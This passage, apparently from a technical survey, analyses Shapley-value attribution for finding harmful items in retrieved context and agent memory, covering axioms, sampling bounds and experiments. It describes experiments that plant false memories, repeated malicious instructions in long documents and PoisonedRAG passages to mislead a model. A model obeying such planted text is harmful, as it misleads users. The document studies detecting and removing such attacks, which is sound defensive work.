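Why average over orderings, and not in some other way? Shapley's answer was to write down conditions that a fair division should meet and prove that only one formula satisfies them, a result that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry also states. Patel and colleagues give the conditions in the form of four axioms, with the retrieved sources as the players:

- Efficiency, which Moehle and colleagues call full attribution: the scores of all items add up to v(N) − v(∅).
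- Symmetry: if two items make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- Null player: an item whose marginal contribution to every coalition is 0 gets a score of 0.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each item's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

(Patel and colleagues first subtract v(∅) from every value so that an empty context counts as 0. This doesn't change any marginal contribution.)

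The proof of efficiency takes one line. In any ordering, let S₀ be the empty context, S₁ the context after the first item, and so on up to Sₙ = N. The changes along the way are

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(N) − v(∅)

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every ordering gives this same total, so the average over all orderings gives it too, as does the average over a sample of them.

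Efficiency means that the Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's score with retrieval and its score without it, so their total does not measure the amount of harm. In the running example, the model fails both with the full context and with none, so the total is 0. G's value of 1/3 cancels the negative values of F1 and F2, even though adding those two items to a context that holds only G lowers the score by a full point.

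By symmetry, two copies of a false claim get equal blame, however the retriever ranked them, as long as they affect the model's answer in the same way. If the first passage in the prompt has more influence on the answer, the two copies make different marginal contributions and can get different scores. By the null player axiom, text that has no effect on the answer in any coalition gets no blame. An item that helps in some coalitions and hurts in others can also average 0. Additivity lets us grade an answer on several points, or with several graders, and add up each item's blame.

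These four conditions allow only one formula. We can write any value function with v(∅) = 0 as a sum of pieces, one for each group of items, where a piece counts only if the whole group is present. In the running example, the pieces are +1 for {G}, −1 for {G, F1}, −1 for {G, F2} and +1 for {G, F1, F2}. The last piece is there because the grade falls by only one point, not two, when both false items are present. For each piece, items outside the group are null players and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to the piece. By additivity, each item's score is the sum of its shares. F1 gets half of −1 and a third of +1, which is −1/6. G gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. The true item and the false item split the loss from their conflict equally, and G scores higher only because of the +1 it earns alone.

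Leave-one-out satisfies three of the axioms. A null player has a leave-one-out effect of 0, interchangeable items have equal effects, and an item's effect under the sum of two value functions is the sum of its effects under each. In their comparison of methods, Patel and colleagues mark leave-one-out as failing only efficiency. This contradicts the well-known paper *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which lists symmetry, null player and additivity as its conditions for a fair valuation and asserts that leave-one-out violates them. The paper also claims that any rule satisfying all three must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out is a counterexample, and uniqueness requires efficiency as well.

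Efficiency has to hold for more than the context at hand. In the running example, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0, which add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 0. But if we drop F2 and score only G and F1, the scores are 0 and −1, which sum to −1, while the total to divide is still 0. Game theorists call this smaller problem a subgame, since it uses the same value function on fewer players. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for any given game, applying the axioms to its subgames and to the sums and differences of those subgames is enough to determine the Shapley value. This makes the axioms easier to accept for retrieval, because we only need fair division in games that we can build from the retrieved items and the value function we already have.

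### Do the axioms hold for log-likelihoods?

Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms behind these guarantees generally don't hold for retrieved documents, because the log-likelihood is non-additive and documents interact. They still recommend Shapley values on practical grounds.

The objection is based on the wrong meaning of "additive". The additivity axiom is about two value functions, v and w, on the same items, and it requires that each item's score under v + w equal its score under v plus its score under w. In another passage, Nematov and colleagues describe additivity as v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for coalitions with no items in common. This is a property of one value function, and it means that the items don't interact. The log-likelihood lacks this second property, but the axioms don't require it. They hold for any function that assigns a finite number to each coalition.

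The figures from the case of partial overlap make a good test. With G always in the prompt, the probability of the wrong date is 0.01 without F1 and F2, 0.90 with one of them and 0.99 with both. Treat F1 and F2 as the only two players. The first one to go in raises the log-likelihood by 4.50 and the second by a further 0.10. Each comes first half of the time, so each has a Shapley value of (4.50 + 0.10)/2 = 2.30. The two scores are equal, as symmetry requires, and add up to 4.60, which is ln 0.99 − ln 0.01, as efficiency requires. If the log-likelihood were additive over items, the total increase would have been 9.00. (The leave-one-out effects, at 0.10 each, account for only 0.20 of the 4.60.)

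The additivity axiom is useful when the value function is a log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each of these is also a value function. An item's score for the whole response is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, so we could trace a wrong date to the item that made it likely.

Patel and colleagues use additivity in the same way. They break an answer into key points and have a model rate how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value for one point is the rating of its best source. If two sources have ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, the pair has a value of 0.9, not 1.5, so the value function isn't additive over items. The sources share the first 0.6 equally, and the better one gets the remaining 0.3, which gives Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.3. Because the Shapley value is additive over key points, they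 can then sum each source's scores across all of them.

The guarantees can fail because of how we measure v. If we generate and grade a new answer each time a coalition comes up, the same coalition can get two different values, and the intermediate terms in the efficiency proof no longer cancel. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing each coalition's value and reusing it. The axioms then hold exactly for the stored values, which include any errors the grader made.

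### From dividing payoffs to retrieved text

Work on training data is the later use of Shapley's 1953 idea closest to this one. Leave-one-out was already established there, and the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Cook in 1977. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Ghorbani and Zou and, separately, Jia and colleagues pioneered this use of the Shapley value in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou named their method Data Shapley. Its players are training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S.

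Ghorbani and Zou searched for harmful data in three datasets containing wrongly labeled examples. They trained a different kind of model on each dataset and inspected the examples from the lowest score to the highest. Inspecting in order of Shapley score found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections on all three. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the logistic regression, but for the other two models it did about as well as random inspection. In another experiment, they scored 22 British health centers as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, and one center had a noticeably negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but that center's patients showed no significant link between age and the disease.

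Wang, Lin and colleagues later asked how often the sign of a score flips when the rest of the training data changes. They derived an upper bound on the probability of a wrong sign, and the bound was smaller for the Shapley value than for leave-one-out. A smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller probability, but the Shapley signs were also more stable in their experiments. To derive the bound, they assumed that an example matters less as the dataset grows. This is reasonable for training data and for redundant passages, but it fails for joint harm, where an item has no effect until its partner is present. The result therefore doesn't apply to every retrieved context.

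Computing a coalition's value takes less work for retrieved text than for training data. Ghorbani and Zou had to train a model for each coalition, while Nematov and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues (for the exact scores they compare their method with) only had to give an existing model a different prompt. This makes the exact calculation feasible for a handful of documents, but a context of twenty items has 1,048,576 coalitions.

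## How many model runs does a Shapley estimate need?

The exact Shapley value averages over every ordering of the items, but we can estimate an average from a sample. Yang and colleagues draw L orderings at random and average each item's marginal contribution over those. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the n retrieved items, run the model on the empty context and on the full context, and store both values.
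2. Draw an ordering of the items at random, with every ordering equally likely.
3. Add the items to an empty context one at a time in that order. After each addition, look up the value of the current coalition. If it isn't stored yet, run the model on that coalition, grade the answer and store the grade.
4. Credit each item with the change in value when it went in.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are L orderings.
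6. Divide each item's total by L.

For a fixed set of stored values, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. The scores in every sample add up to v(N) − v(∅), so if one item's estimate is too high, the other items' estimates are too low by the same total amount.

### Counting the runs

Every ordering of the n items starts at the empty context and ends at the full one, and the program runs those two only once. In between, each ordering passes through n − 1 other coalitions. Sampling L orderings therefore takes at most L(n − 1) + 2 runs, compared with n + 1 for leave-one-out and 2ⁿ for all coalitions.

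| Items | Leave-one-out | Sampling, L = 10 (at most) | Sampling, L = 16 (at most) | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 62 | 98 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 92 | 146 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 192 | 306 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 51 | 492 | 786 | about 10¹⁵ |

For short contexts, sampling saves few model runs. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 orderings for contexts with five retrieved items plus one or two planted ones. Seven items form 128 coalitions, so 128 runs give the exact Shapley values. The sample needs at most 98 runs, or about 64 on average if values are stored, because orderings often share coalitions. Yang and colleagues call it infeasible to go through all orderings of a context of realistic size, but the 5,040 orderings of seven items all use the same 128 coalitions. With six items there are only 64 coalitions.

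Of the two methods, only sampling is feasible for long contexts. Its total computation still grows roughly with the square of the number of items, as it does for leave-one-out. Wang and colleagues timed sampling on contexts of 10,000 to 40,000 words, split into 100-word pieces. A 40,000-word context has 400 pieces, and sampling 20 orderings of them needs up to 7,982 model runs.

A run in a Shapley sample takes less time than a leave-one-out run, though, because the coalitions along an ordering hold half of the items on average. In timings by Wang and colleagues, with 50 retrieved texts per question from Natural Questions, leave-one-out took 32.5 seconds for 51 runs, or 0.64 seconds each. Shapley sampling with ten orderings took 152 seconds for up to 492 runs, or about 0.31 seconds each.

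### What the error bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers. Grades lie between 0 and 1, so every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. If φᵢ is the exact Shapley value computed from the stored grades and φ̂ᵢ is the estimate, then

Pr(maxᵢ |φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2n · exp(−Lε²/2)

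The left side is the probability that at least one of the n estimates is off by ε or more. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the error that we can rule out with probability 1 − δ:

ε = √(2 ln(2n/δ) / L)

For seven items, 16 orderings and 95% confidence, the error bound is √(2 · ln 280 / 16), or about 0.84. This is nearly useless when scores range from −1 to 1 and the cutoff is −0.05. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 4,500 orderings, almost all of the 5,040 possible. For 50 items and 10 orderings, the bound is 1.23.

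Because L is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many orderings. The number of items has much less effect on how many orderings are needed, since it enters only through a logarithm. Going from 7 to 50 items raises that number by about a third, although each ordering then takes more runs.

The bound also assumes a value function between 0 and 1. If the values range from 0 to B, the error grows by a factor of B and the required number of orderings by B². In the earlier example of partial overlap, the log-likelihood of the wrong date varied by 4.6, so the same absolute accuracy would take about 21 times as many orderings.

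Yang and colleagues point out that the bound is a worst case and doesn't give the number of orderings needed in practice. They also show that if every exact score is at least γ away from the cutoff, 2 ln(2n/δ) / γ² orderings are enough to put all items on the correct side with probability 1 − δ. In the running example, F1 and F2 score −1/6, which is 0.117 below the cutoff, and the formula gives about 700 orderings, even though three items have only six possible orderings.

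### How often a small sample misses the harm

The running example is much easier than the worst case. F1 contributes −1 in the ordering (G, F1, F2) and 0 in the other five. With 16 orderings, the standard error of its score is about 0.09, while the bound for three items guarantees only 0.77.

The sample may never include the one ordering in which F1 does harm. This happens with probability (5/6)^L, and F1 then scores exactly 0, as it does under leave-one-out. To repair the answer, we also have to find F2, which does harm in a different ordering.

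| Orderings sampled | F1 missed | F1 and F2 both found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 23% |
| 8 | 23% | 57% |
| 16 | 5% | 89% |

In this table, an item counts as found if its harm appears at least once. With 16 orderings, one appearance gives a score of −1/16, or −0.0625, which is below the cutoff of −0.05. With 20 orderings, one appearance gives exactly −0.05, which isn't below the cutoff, so F1's harm has to appear twice. The probability of missing F1 rises from 3% at 19 orderings to 13% at 20. More orderings make the estimate more accurate, but with a fixed cutoff they don't always make detection more likely.

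If the model can give the right date without G, F1 does harm in half of all orderings, so the chance that it does no harm in any of four random orderings is only about 6%.

In the real case about John's trip, the two paraphrases received unequal scores. These scores would be consistent with one paraphrase causing a half-point drop in 3 of the 16 orderings and the other in 7. If both were equally likely to cause the drop, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

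Extra copies of a harmful item make each copy harder to find. Suppose v is the probability of a bad output and r items are each enough to produce it. Only the first of these items in an ordering raises v, so each gets credit in 1/r of the orderings. With five copies, five random orderings will miss a given copy 33% of the time.

### What happened when researchers used more orderings

Wang and colleagues' experiments provide a rough check of this arithmetic. The researchers planted five malicious instructions or texts per question and compared their own, faster method with the sampled Shapley value. Precision is the share of malicious texts among the five pieces of text that a method ranked as most responsible for the bad output. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The first three datasets contain long documents with planted instructions, and the other three contain 50 retrieved texts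 per question.

| Dataset | Orderings | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 5 → 20 | 0.68 → 0.95 | 456 → 1,876 |
| NarrativeQA | 5 → 20 | 0.71 → 0.93 | 1,043 → 4,280 |
| QMSum | 5 → 20 | 0.79 → 0.98 | 418 → 1,703 |
| Natural Questions | 10 → 20 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 152 → 304 |
| HotpotQA | 10 → 20 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 146 → 282 |
| MS MARCO | 10 → 20 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 108 → 206 |

(For NarrativeQA at 20 orderings, the text of the paper gives 4,564 seconds, not 4,280.)

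If every planted instruction is sufficient alone, 67% of them on average should receive credit with five orderings, and 99% with 20. The measured precision on the long documents was close to this, at 68 to 79% with five orderings and 93 to 98% with 20. Most of the errors at five orderings were probably sampling errors. Using 20 orderings removed nearly all of them but took about four times as much computation, which on NarrativeQA meant more than an hour for one output.

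On the retrieved texts, the same arithmetic predicts 89% at 10 orderings and 99% at 20. The measured values were lower and rose by only 3 to 7 points, so sampling error can't explain most of the remaining mistakes. Some of the planted texts may not have been sufficient on their own, or may not have been among the 50 that the retriever returned.

Yang and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 orderings on their 745 cases. For a case with k planted items, they measured recall as the share of those items that were among the k lowest-scoring ones. Recall rose from 67.6% at 4 orderings to 85.9% at 16. The share of cases in which the method selected every planted item rose from 68.1% to 86.7%, and the share in which it selected those items and no others rose from 37.3% to 47.0%.

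The number of harmless items selected by mistake hardly changed, at 0.58 per case with 4 orderings, 0.69 with 8 and 0.62 with 16. If sampling error had caused most of these mistakes, they should have become rarer with more orderings. Some harmless items may truly have negative Shapley values in these contexts, or errors in the stored grades may have made them look harmful.

Far larger samples are affordable if v doesn't require a language model. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, trained a network of 3 million parameters to predict how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. They use its Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep, so they look for useful text and not for harmful text. In one test they hid five relevant sentences in a long document, kept the top-scoring 10, 20 or 30% of sentences, and averaged the recall of the hidden ones.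 They scored the sentences with the same network in both ways:

| Scoring method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, exact | 0.685 |
| Shapley, 50 orderings | 0.655 |
| Shapley, 200 orderings | 0.681 |
| Shapley, 500 orderings | 0.687 |
| Shapley, 1,000 orderings | 0.688 |

The Shapley scores overtook leave-one-out at about 400 orderings, and even at 1,000 the difference was only 0.003. Leave-one-out has no sampling error, since it tests every comparison that it uses. Where redundancy matters little, a small Shapley sample can add more error than the better definition removes. (How the two methods compare on harmful items is the subject of the next section.)

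The same network needed far fewer orderings for an easier task. On HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues measured how often a sentence that supports the answer ranked above one that doesn't. The rate was 0.719 with 10 orderings, 0.750 with 50 and 0.752 with 150. In their theory, the required number depends on the gap in score between the last item above the cut and the first one below it. If the two scores are nearly equal, separating the items takes a very large sample of orderings.

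### Errors that more orderings leave in place

The Hoeffding bound limits the difference between the estimate and the exact Shapley value of the stored grades. If those grades are wrong, more orderings lead to a more accurate average of wrong numbers. Yang and colleagues state this restriction explicitly. Chen and colleagues build it into their bound, in which the total error is at most

B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / L) + 2η

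where η is the largest error in the value of any coalition. It counts twice because a marginal contribution is the difference between two values, and each can be off by η. A larger L shrinks only the first term. Chen and colleagues apply the bound to their trained network, but the algebra is the same for a model's sampled answers or a judge's grades.

In the running example, {G} is the only coalition with a grade of 1. If the model happens to give the wrong date in that run, or the judge misreads its answer, the program stores a 0. With that one error, all eight coalitions have a value of 0, so G, F1 and F2 all score 0 no matter how many orderings we sample.

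Noise can also make harmless items look harmful. Suppose a context contains seven irrelevant items, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time whichever ones it is given. If we run each of the 128 coalitions once and compute exact Shapley values from the grades, each item's score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 and falls below −0.05 more than a third of the time. Leave-one-out scores from single runs are noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.65, because they don't average over other coalitions.

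To reduce the noise, we have to grade several answers per coalition. Bringing the standard deviation down to 0.025, half of the tolerance, would take about 35 answers for each of the 128 coalitions. It helps to start by repeating the runs for the empty context, the full context, the seven single items and the seven contexts with one item missing, because these 16 coalitions account for about four fifths of the noise variance in each score.

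Another option is to generate and grade a new answer every time a coalition comes up, instead of storing the grades. More orderings then average out the model's randomness along with the sampling error. But this takes more runs, and the efficiency axiom no longer holds exactly. It also doesn't fix systematic errors, such as a judge always rejecting "12/2023" as an answer to a question about December 2023.

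### Truncated sampling

Ghorbani and Zou's truncated Monte Carlo method for training data saves runs by cutting orderings short. Once the value of the growing coalition is within a set tolerance of v(N), the program stops evaluating that ordering and gives its remaining items a contribution of 0. This is usually reasonable for training data, because a model that already performs about as well as one trained on the full dataset rarely changes much with a few more examples.

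For harmful items, whether stopping before all items are added affects the estimate depends on the value function. In the running example, let v be the probability of the wrong date, so that v(N) = 1. Once F1 or F2 is added, v stays at 1, so stopping there saves runs without changing the estimate.

If the model answers incorrectly both with the full context and with none, correctness grades give both v(N) and the value of the empty context as 0. A rule that stops at the first match with v(N) then stops before adding any items, so every item scores 0. The rule can therefore miss a helpful item that would raise the grade and a later harmful item that would lower it again.

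Truncation also requires the program to go through each ordering one step at a time. Without truncation, we can draw all the orderings in advance, list the distinct coalitions and run the model on them in parallel.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values without walking orderings. It samples coalitions, finds their values and fits a linear model to them:

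v(S) ≈ v(∅) + (sum of aᵢ over the items i in S)

The coefficient aᵢ is the score of item i. The fit minimizes the squared errors, with each coalition weighted by

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten items, a coalition of one item has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weights for the empty and full contexts are infinite, so the model has to match those two values exactly. If the fit includes every coalition, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values.

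We can check this on the running example. All six remaining coalitions have the same weight, 1/3. Since v(∅) and v(N) are both 0, the coefficients must add up to 0, and F1 and F2 must have the same coefficient, a, because they are interchangeable. That makes G's coefficient −2a. The six squared errors add up to

(1 + 2a)² + 4a² + 4a² = 1 + 4a + 12a²

which is smallest at a = −1/6. So F1 and F2 score −1/6 and G scores 1/3, the same as before.

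A linear fit gets more information from each run than sampling orderings does, because each coalition's value helps determine the coefficients of all n items. In a sampled ordering, that value enters only two marginal contributions, those of the item just added and the item added next.

Nematov and colleagues measured how closely these methods match exact Shapley values. They used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question, and computed exact Shapley values for the log-likelihood from all 1,024 coalitions. They then ran each approximation with 32, 64 or 100 coalition values.

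Kernel SHAP was the most accurate method on both datasets and with all three models. With 100 values, its correlation with the exact scores was above 0.95. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure, compares the order of every pair of documents. It was above 0.7 on the biomedical questions and above 0.6 on Natural Questions, so at least 80% of pairs were in the right order. ContextCite, another method based on a linear fit, was nearly as accurate.

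Truncated sampling improved with more values but remained less accurate, probably because 100 values cover only about 11 full orderings of ten documents, and 32 values cover three. Beta Shapley, which gives coalition sizes different weights, improved little or even got worse with more values. It estimates a different average, so it need not converge to the Shapley value.

All the methods found the single most important document about 80% of the time. They differed more when Nematov and colleagues compared each method's top two documents with the pair whose removal lowered the log-likelihood the most. On Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two documents with the highest exact Shapley values included 79% of that pair on average. Truncated sampling reached 62%, 68% and 72% with 32, 64 and 100 model runs. Kernel SHAP reached 74% with 32 runs and 79% with 64, so it matched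 the exact calculation on this test with a sixteenth of the runs.

These tests covered documents that support a response. Kernel SHAP may need more values to find harm that appears in only a few coalitions, because its scores are fitted only to the coalitions it samples. In the running example, if the sample omits {G}, every sampled value is 0, and so the fitted scores are all 0.

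## Does Shapley find more harmful items than leave-one-out in experiments?

Shapley finds far more harmful items than leave-one-out when the items are redundant. For the other kinds of harm, the two methods repair about the same number of answers. The most direct evidence comes from the *MeClear* experiments, in which Yang and colleagues planted false memories in an agent's context and tried to find them with both methods.

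### Building the MeClear test cases

The memories came from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations and questions about them. Yang and colleagues used Mem0, a memory system for agents, to turn ten conversations into 11,302 memory records. For each question, the system retrieved five records, the language model Kimi-k2.6 wrote the answer, and a second model, Qwen3.6-Flash, graded it.

The benchmark has 1,540 questions of the types used in the experiment. Only 624 were usable, because the agent had to answer a question correctly every time before any false memories were planted. A third model, Qwen3.7-Plus, then wrote the false memories. The checks described earlier removed most of these, leaving 745 test cases based on 368 questions. In 375 cases, one false memory was enough to spoil the answer (direct harm). Another 285 cases contained a redundant pair and 85 a joint pair, for a total of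 1,115 planted memories.

Both methods scored the same fixed context of six or seven memories and flagged every memory with a score below −0.05. MeClear estimated its Shapley values from 16 random orderings. Yang and colleagues then compared the methods on four measures:

- Recall looks only at the ranking. If a case has two planted memories, it is the share of them among the two lowest-scoring memories.
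- Complete-set recall is the share of cases in which the method flagged every planted memory.
- Exact match also requires that the method flagged nothing else.
- Recovery is the share of cases in which the agent answered correctly in two new trials after the deletion.

Recovery matters most when the goal is a correct answer, but exact match matters more when someone plans to correct or delete the stored records, because a wrongly flagged record may be useful for another question.

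### A case with two false memories

In one of the redundant cases, the question is how some dogs reacted to snow, and the right answer is that they were confused. The two planted memories are paraphrases of each other, one describing the dogs as excited and the other as thrilled.

With only the five retrieved memories, the answer got a grade of 1. Adding either or both of the false memories lowered the grade to 0. With both present, removing just one left the grade at 0, so each had a leave-one-out score of 0. Leave-one-out therefore flagged nothing, and the answer stayed wrong.

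MeClear's estimates for the two planted false memories were −0.281 and −0.156. Only these two memories were below the cutoff, so MeClear deleted them. The grade rose to 1, and the agent answered correctly in both new trials.

Both estimates roughly match the −1/6 that F1 and F2 score in the running example. They use only 16 orderings, so the gap between them doesn't show that one paraphrase did more harm than the other.

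### Results for each kind of harm

Over all 745 cases, MeClear's recall was 85.9% and leave-one-out's was 38.3%. Recovery was 82.3% for MeClear and 56.8% for leave-one-out. The averages hide large differences between the three kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Cases | Recall, leave-one-out | Recall, MeClear | Recovery, leave-one-out | Recovery, MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 375 | 68.3% | 83.2% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
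| Redundant | 285 | 12.3% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Joint | 85 | about 59%* | 87.1% | about 92%* | 91.8% |
| All | 745 | 38.3% | 85.9% | 56.8% | 82.3% |

(The starred figures are not in the paper. They are what leave-one-out must have scored on the joint cases to reach its overall figures.)

The redundant row matches the redundant-harm theorem's prediction. Leave-one-out's recall was 12.3%, below the 29% expected from ranking the seven memories at random and taking the bottom two. This can happen when both planted memories score 0 and random variation in the answers gives some harmless memories a negative score. The type of error made little difference. When Yang and colleagues divided the redundant pairs into explicit conflicts, wrong facts and wrong times, leave-one-out's recovery was between 5.9% and 7.1% for all three, while MeClear's was between 63.7% and 78.6%.

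MeClear gave a planted memory the lowest Shapley estimate in about nine cases out of ten. But it failed to restore the answer in nearly a third of the redundant cases, and it flagged exactly the planted pair in only 49.1% of them.

MeClear's printed figures for direct harm, 83.2% recall and 89.6% recovery, don't fit its overall results of 85.9% recall and 82.3% recovery. The overall results require about 89.6% recall and 90.7% recovery on the direct cases. This is most likely a copying error, because the printed recall is the same as the recall for redundant harm, and the printed recovery is the same as the recall that the direct cases should have. Correcting the figures makes MeClear look slightly better and doesn't affect the comparison much.

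Another passage in the paper gives MeClear's overall recovery as 80.5% instead of 82.3%. The lower figure is the sum of the 44.0% of cases in which MeClear deleted exactly the planted memories and the 36.5% in which it also deleted harmless ones. Yang and colleagues don't explain the 1.8-point difference, but it may come from cases in which the answer recovered although one planted memory remained, which can happen with a joint pair.

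### Where the improvement comes from

MeClear repaired 212 answers that leave-one-out did not, and leave-one-out repaired 22 that MeClear did not. The difference is 190 answers, or 25.5 percentage points. We can work out how many of them belong to each kind of harm by converting the percentages back into cases:

| Kind of harm | Repaired by leave-one-out | Repaired by MeClear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
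| Direct | 327 | 340 | 13 |
| Redundant | 18 | 195 | 177 |
| Joint | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| All | 423 | 613 | 190 |

(The direct figure for MeClear uses the corrected 90.7%.)

Redundant cases account for 93% of the improvement, partly because of how Yang and colleagues chose them. They checked that either false memory alone kept the answer wrong. Leave-one-out tests the same two contexts when it scores the pair, so this check guaranteed that neither deletion would repair the answer. The experiment confirms that the theorem applies to a real model and that sampled Shapley values usually recover what leave-one-out misses. It can't measure how often leave-one-out fails in ordinary use, because that depends on how often real errors are redundant.

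In the test set, 38% of cases were redundant. If the recovery rates for each kind of harm stayed the same and only that share changed, the overall improvement would fall to about 15 points with 20% of cases redundant, 9 points with 10%, and 3 points with none. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many naturally arising errors are redundant. They planted all the false memories in their tests and used questions that the agent could already answer reliably.

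The 13 extra repairs in the direct cases are weak evidence of an advantage. That number is wins minus losses, and a difference of this size could be due to chance, depending on how many of leave-one-out's 22 wins were direct cases.

### What recall and exact match add

Recall understates how well leave-one-out finds direct harm. In a direct case, deleting the planted memory restores the clean context, which should raise the grade to 1. No other deletion can raise it further, so no other memory can get a lower score. Leave-one-out still ranked a harmless memory first in almost a third of these cases, probably because deleting that memory also happened to repair the answer, so the two memories tied. Recall then depends on how the program breaks the tie. Shapley estimates rarely tie because they average many differences.

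On exact match, though, leave-one-out did better than MeClear in the direct cases. Its overall exact match was 34.2%, or about 255 cases. Almost none of these were redundant pairs and none were joint cases, so it must have flagged exactly the planted memory in at least 65% of the direct cases. MeClear had 350 exact matches, of which 140 were redundant pairs. Even if the other 210 were all direct cases, its rate there would be 56%. The Shapley value averages over small contexts in which a harmless memory may lower the grade for reasons that don't matter in the full context, so MeClear has more chances to flag a harmless memory.

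In the joint cases, leave-one-out repaired 78 of the 85 answers, the same number as MeClear, though Yang and colleagues describe its exact match of zero as a failure.

Leave-one-out probably flagged both memories in most joint cases. Its complete-set recall was 64.1%, or about 478 cases. At most 375 of these can be direct cases, and probably only a few more than the 18 redundant cases it repaired are redundant, so the rest would include most of the joint cases. Since its exact match on joint cases was zero, it must also have flagged at least one harmless memory each time it flagged both harmful ones. This may be because deleting almost any memory changes the answer in these cases.

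Yang and colleagues gave MeClear a further stage that tries smaller deletions and checks the answer after each one. If its results included that stage and leave-one-out's did not, the comparison would be unfair. The exact-match figures suggest that they did not include it. A planted memory ranked lowest in at least 83% of the direct cases, and deleting it alone restores the right answer, so a search for the smallest successful deletion would have produced far more exact matches than 56%. The reported results therefore seem to compare two lists of memories with scores below the same cutoff. (Two other methods that delete several memories at a time came within about five points of MeClear's recovery rate, so the advantage over leave-one-out isn't specific to the Shapley value.)

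### Five copies of an attack

Redundancy is common when someone tries to mislead the model, since repeating a false claim takes an attacker very little effort. Wang and colleagues planted five malicious texts per question, so their experiments cover this situation.

Wang and colleagues first tested long documents from three datasets, using 100 documents from each. GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong answer to the question about each document. At five random places in the document, they inserted the same one-sentence instruction for the model to output that answer when it receives that question. They then split the document into 100-word passages and treated each passage as an item. The average document length ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the datasets, so most contexts had more than 100 items.

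The second set used PoisonedRAG, an existing attack on retrieval systems. It adds texts that look relevant to a chosen question and support a false answer. The three collections each contained between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the model read 50 of them for each question.

The next table compares leave-one-out with the Shapley results from the previous section that used the smaller samples, which were five orderings for the long documents and ten for the retrieved texts. Precision is again the share of malicious items among a method's top five.

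| Dataset | Planted text | Precision, leave-one-out | Precision, Shapley | Time for Shapley ÷ time for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | instruction | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| NarrativeQA | instruction | 0.21 | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| QMSum | instruction | 0.19 | 0.79 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions | false passage | 0.24 | 0.82 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | false passage | 0.27 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| MS MARCO | false passage | 0.34 | 0.71 | 5.7 |

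On Natural Questions, leave-one-out found an average of 1.2 malicious texts among its five choices, and Shapley found 4.1. Shapley had a large advantage even with a very small sample of orderings. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the instruction tests with three other models, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Across all four models, precision on these tests was 0.15 to 0.36 for leave-one-out and 0.60 to 0.79 for Shapley.

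The five malicious texts were not perfect substitutes for one another. If they had been, leave-one-out would have given each a score of 0 and done no better than guessing, which would give a precision of 0.10 on the retrieved texts and about 0.05 on the long documents. Its actual precision was two to four times higher. Deleting one malicious text still lowered the probability of the bad output slightly, sometimes enough for that text to stand out from the other items.

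Recall, the share of malicious items that were among the five choices, equals precision on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The retriever must therefore have returned all five malicious texts almost every time, so missing texts can't explain Shapley's remaining errors on these datasets. On the long documents, recall was lower than precision. For example, Shapley's recall on MuSiQue was 0.55 and its precision was 0.68. Some inserted sentences were split between two passages, so there were about six malicious items to find and only five choices.

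These tests don't measure what happens after a deletion, and a single remaining copy can still produce the bad output. A precision of 0.82 is therefore good evidence of where an attack came from, but it doesn't mean that deleting the five named texts would repair 82% of the answers.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of copies. They used both scores inside a faster search, which tests groups of passages before single ones, and planted the instruction one, three or five times. They also tested instructions split between two neighboring passages, and report that no single score was consistently the best across these settings. The large gap in the table therefore comes from one setting, with five copies and every passage tested separately. With only one copy, there are no duplicates to mask its effect when leave-one-out removes it.

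### Evidence from useful documents

Because redundancy also hides useful items, tests with useful documents show whether it matters when nobody has planted it. In the experiments by Nematov and colleagues described earlier, each question came with ten documents. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. This table gives the average share of the most influential pair that leave-one-out and exact Shapley values put in their top two:

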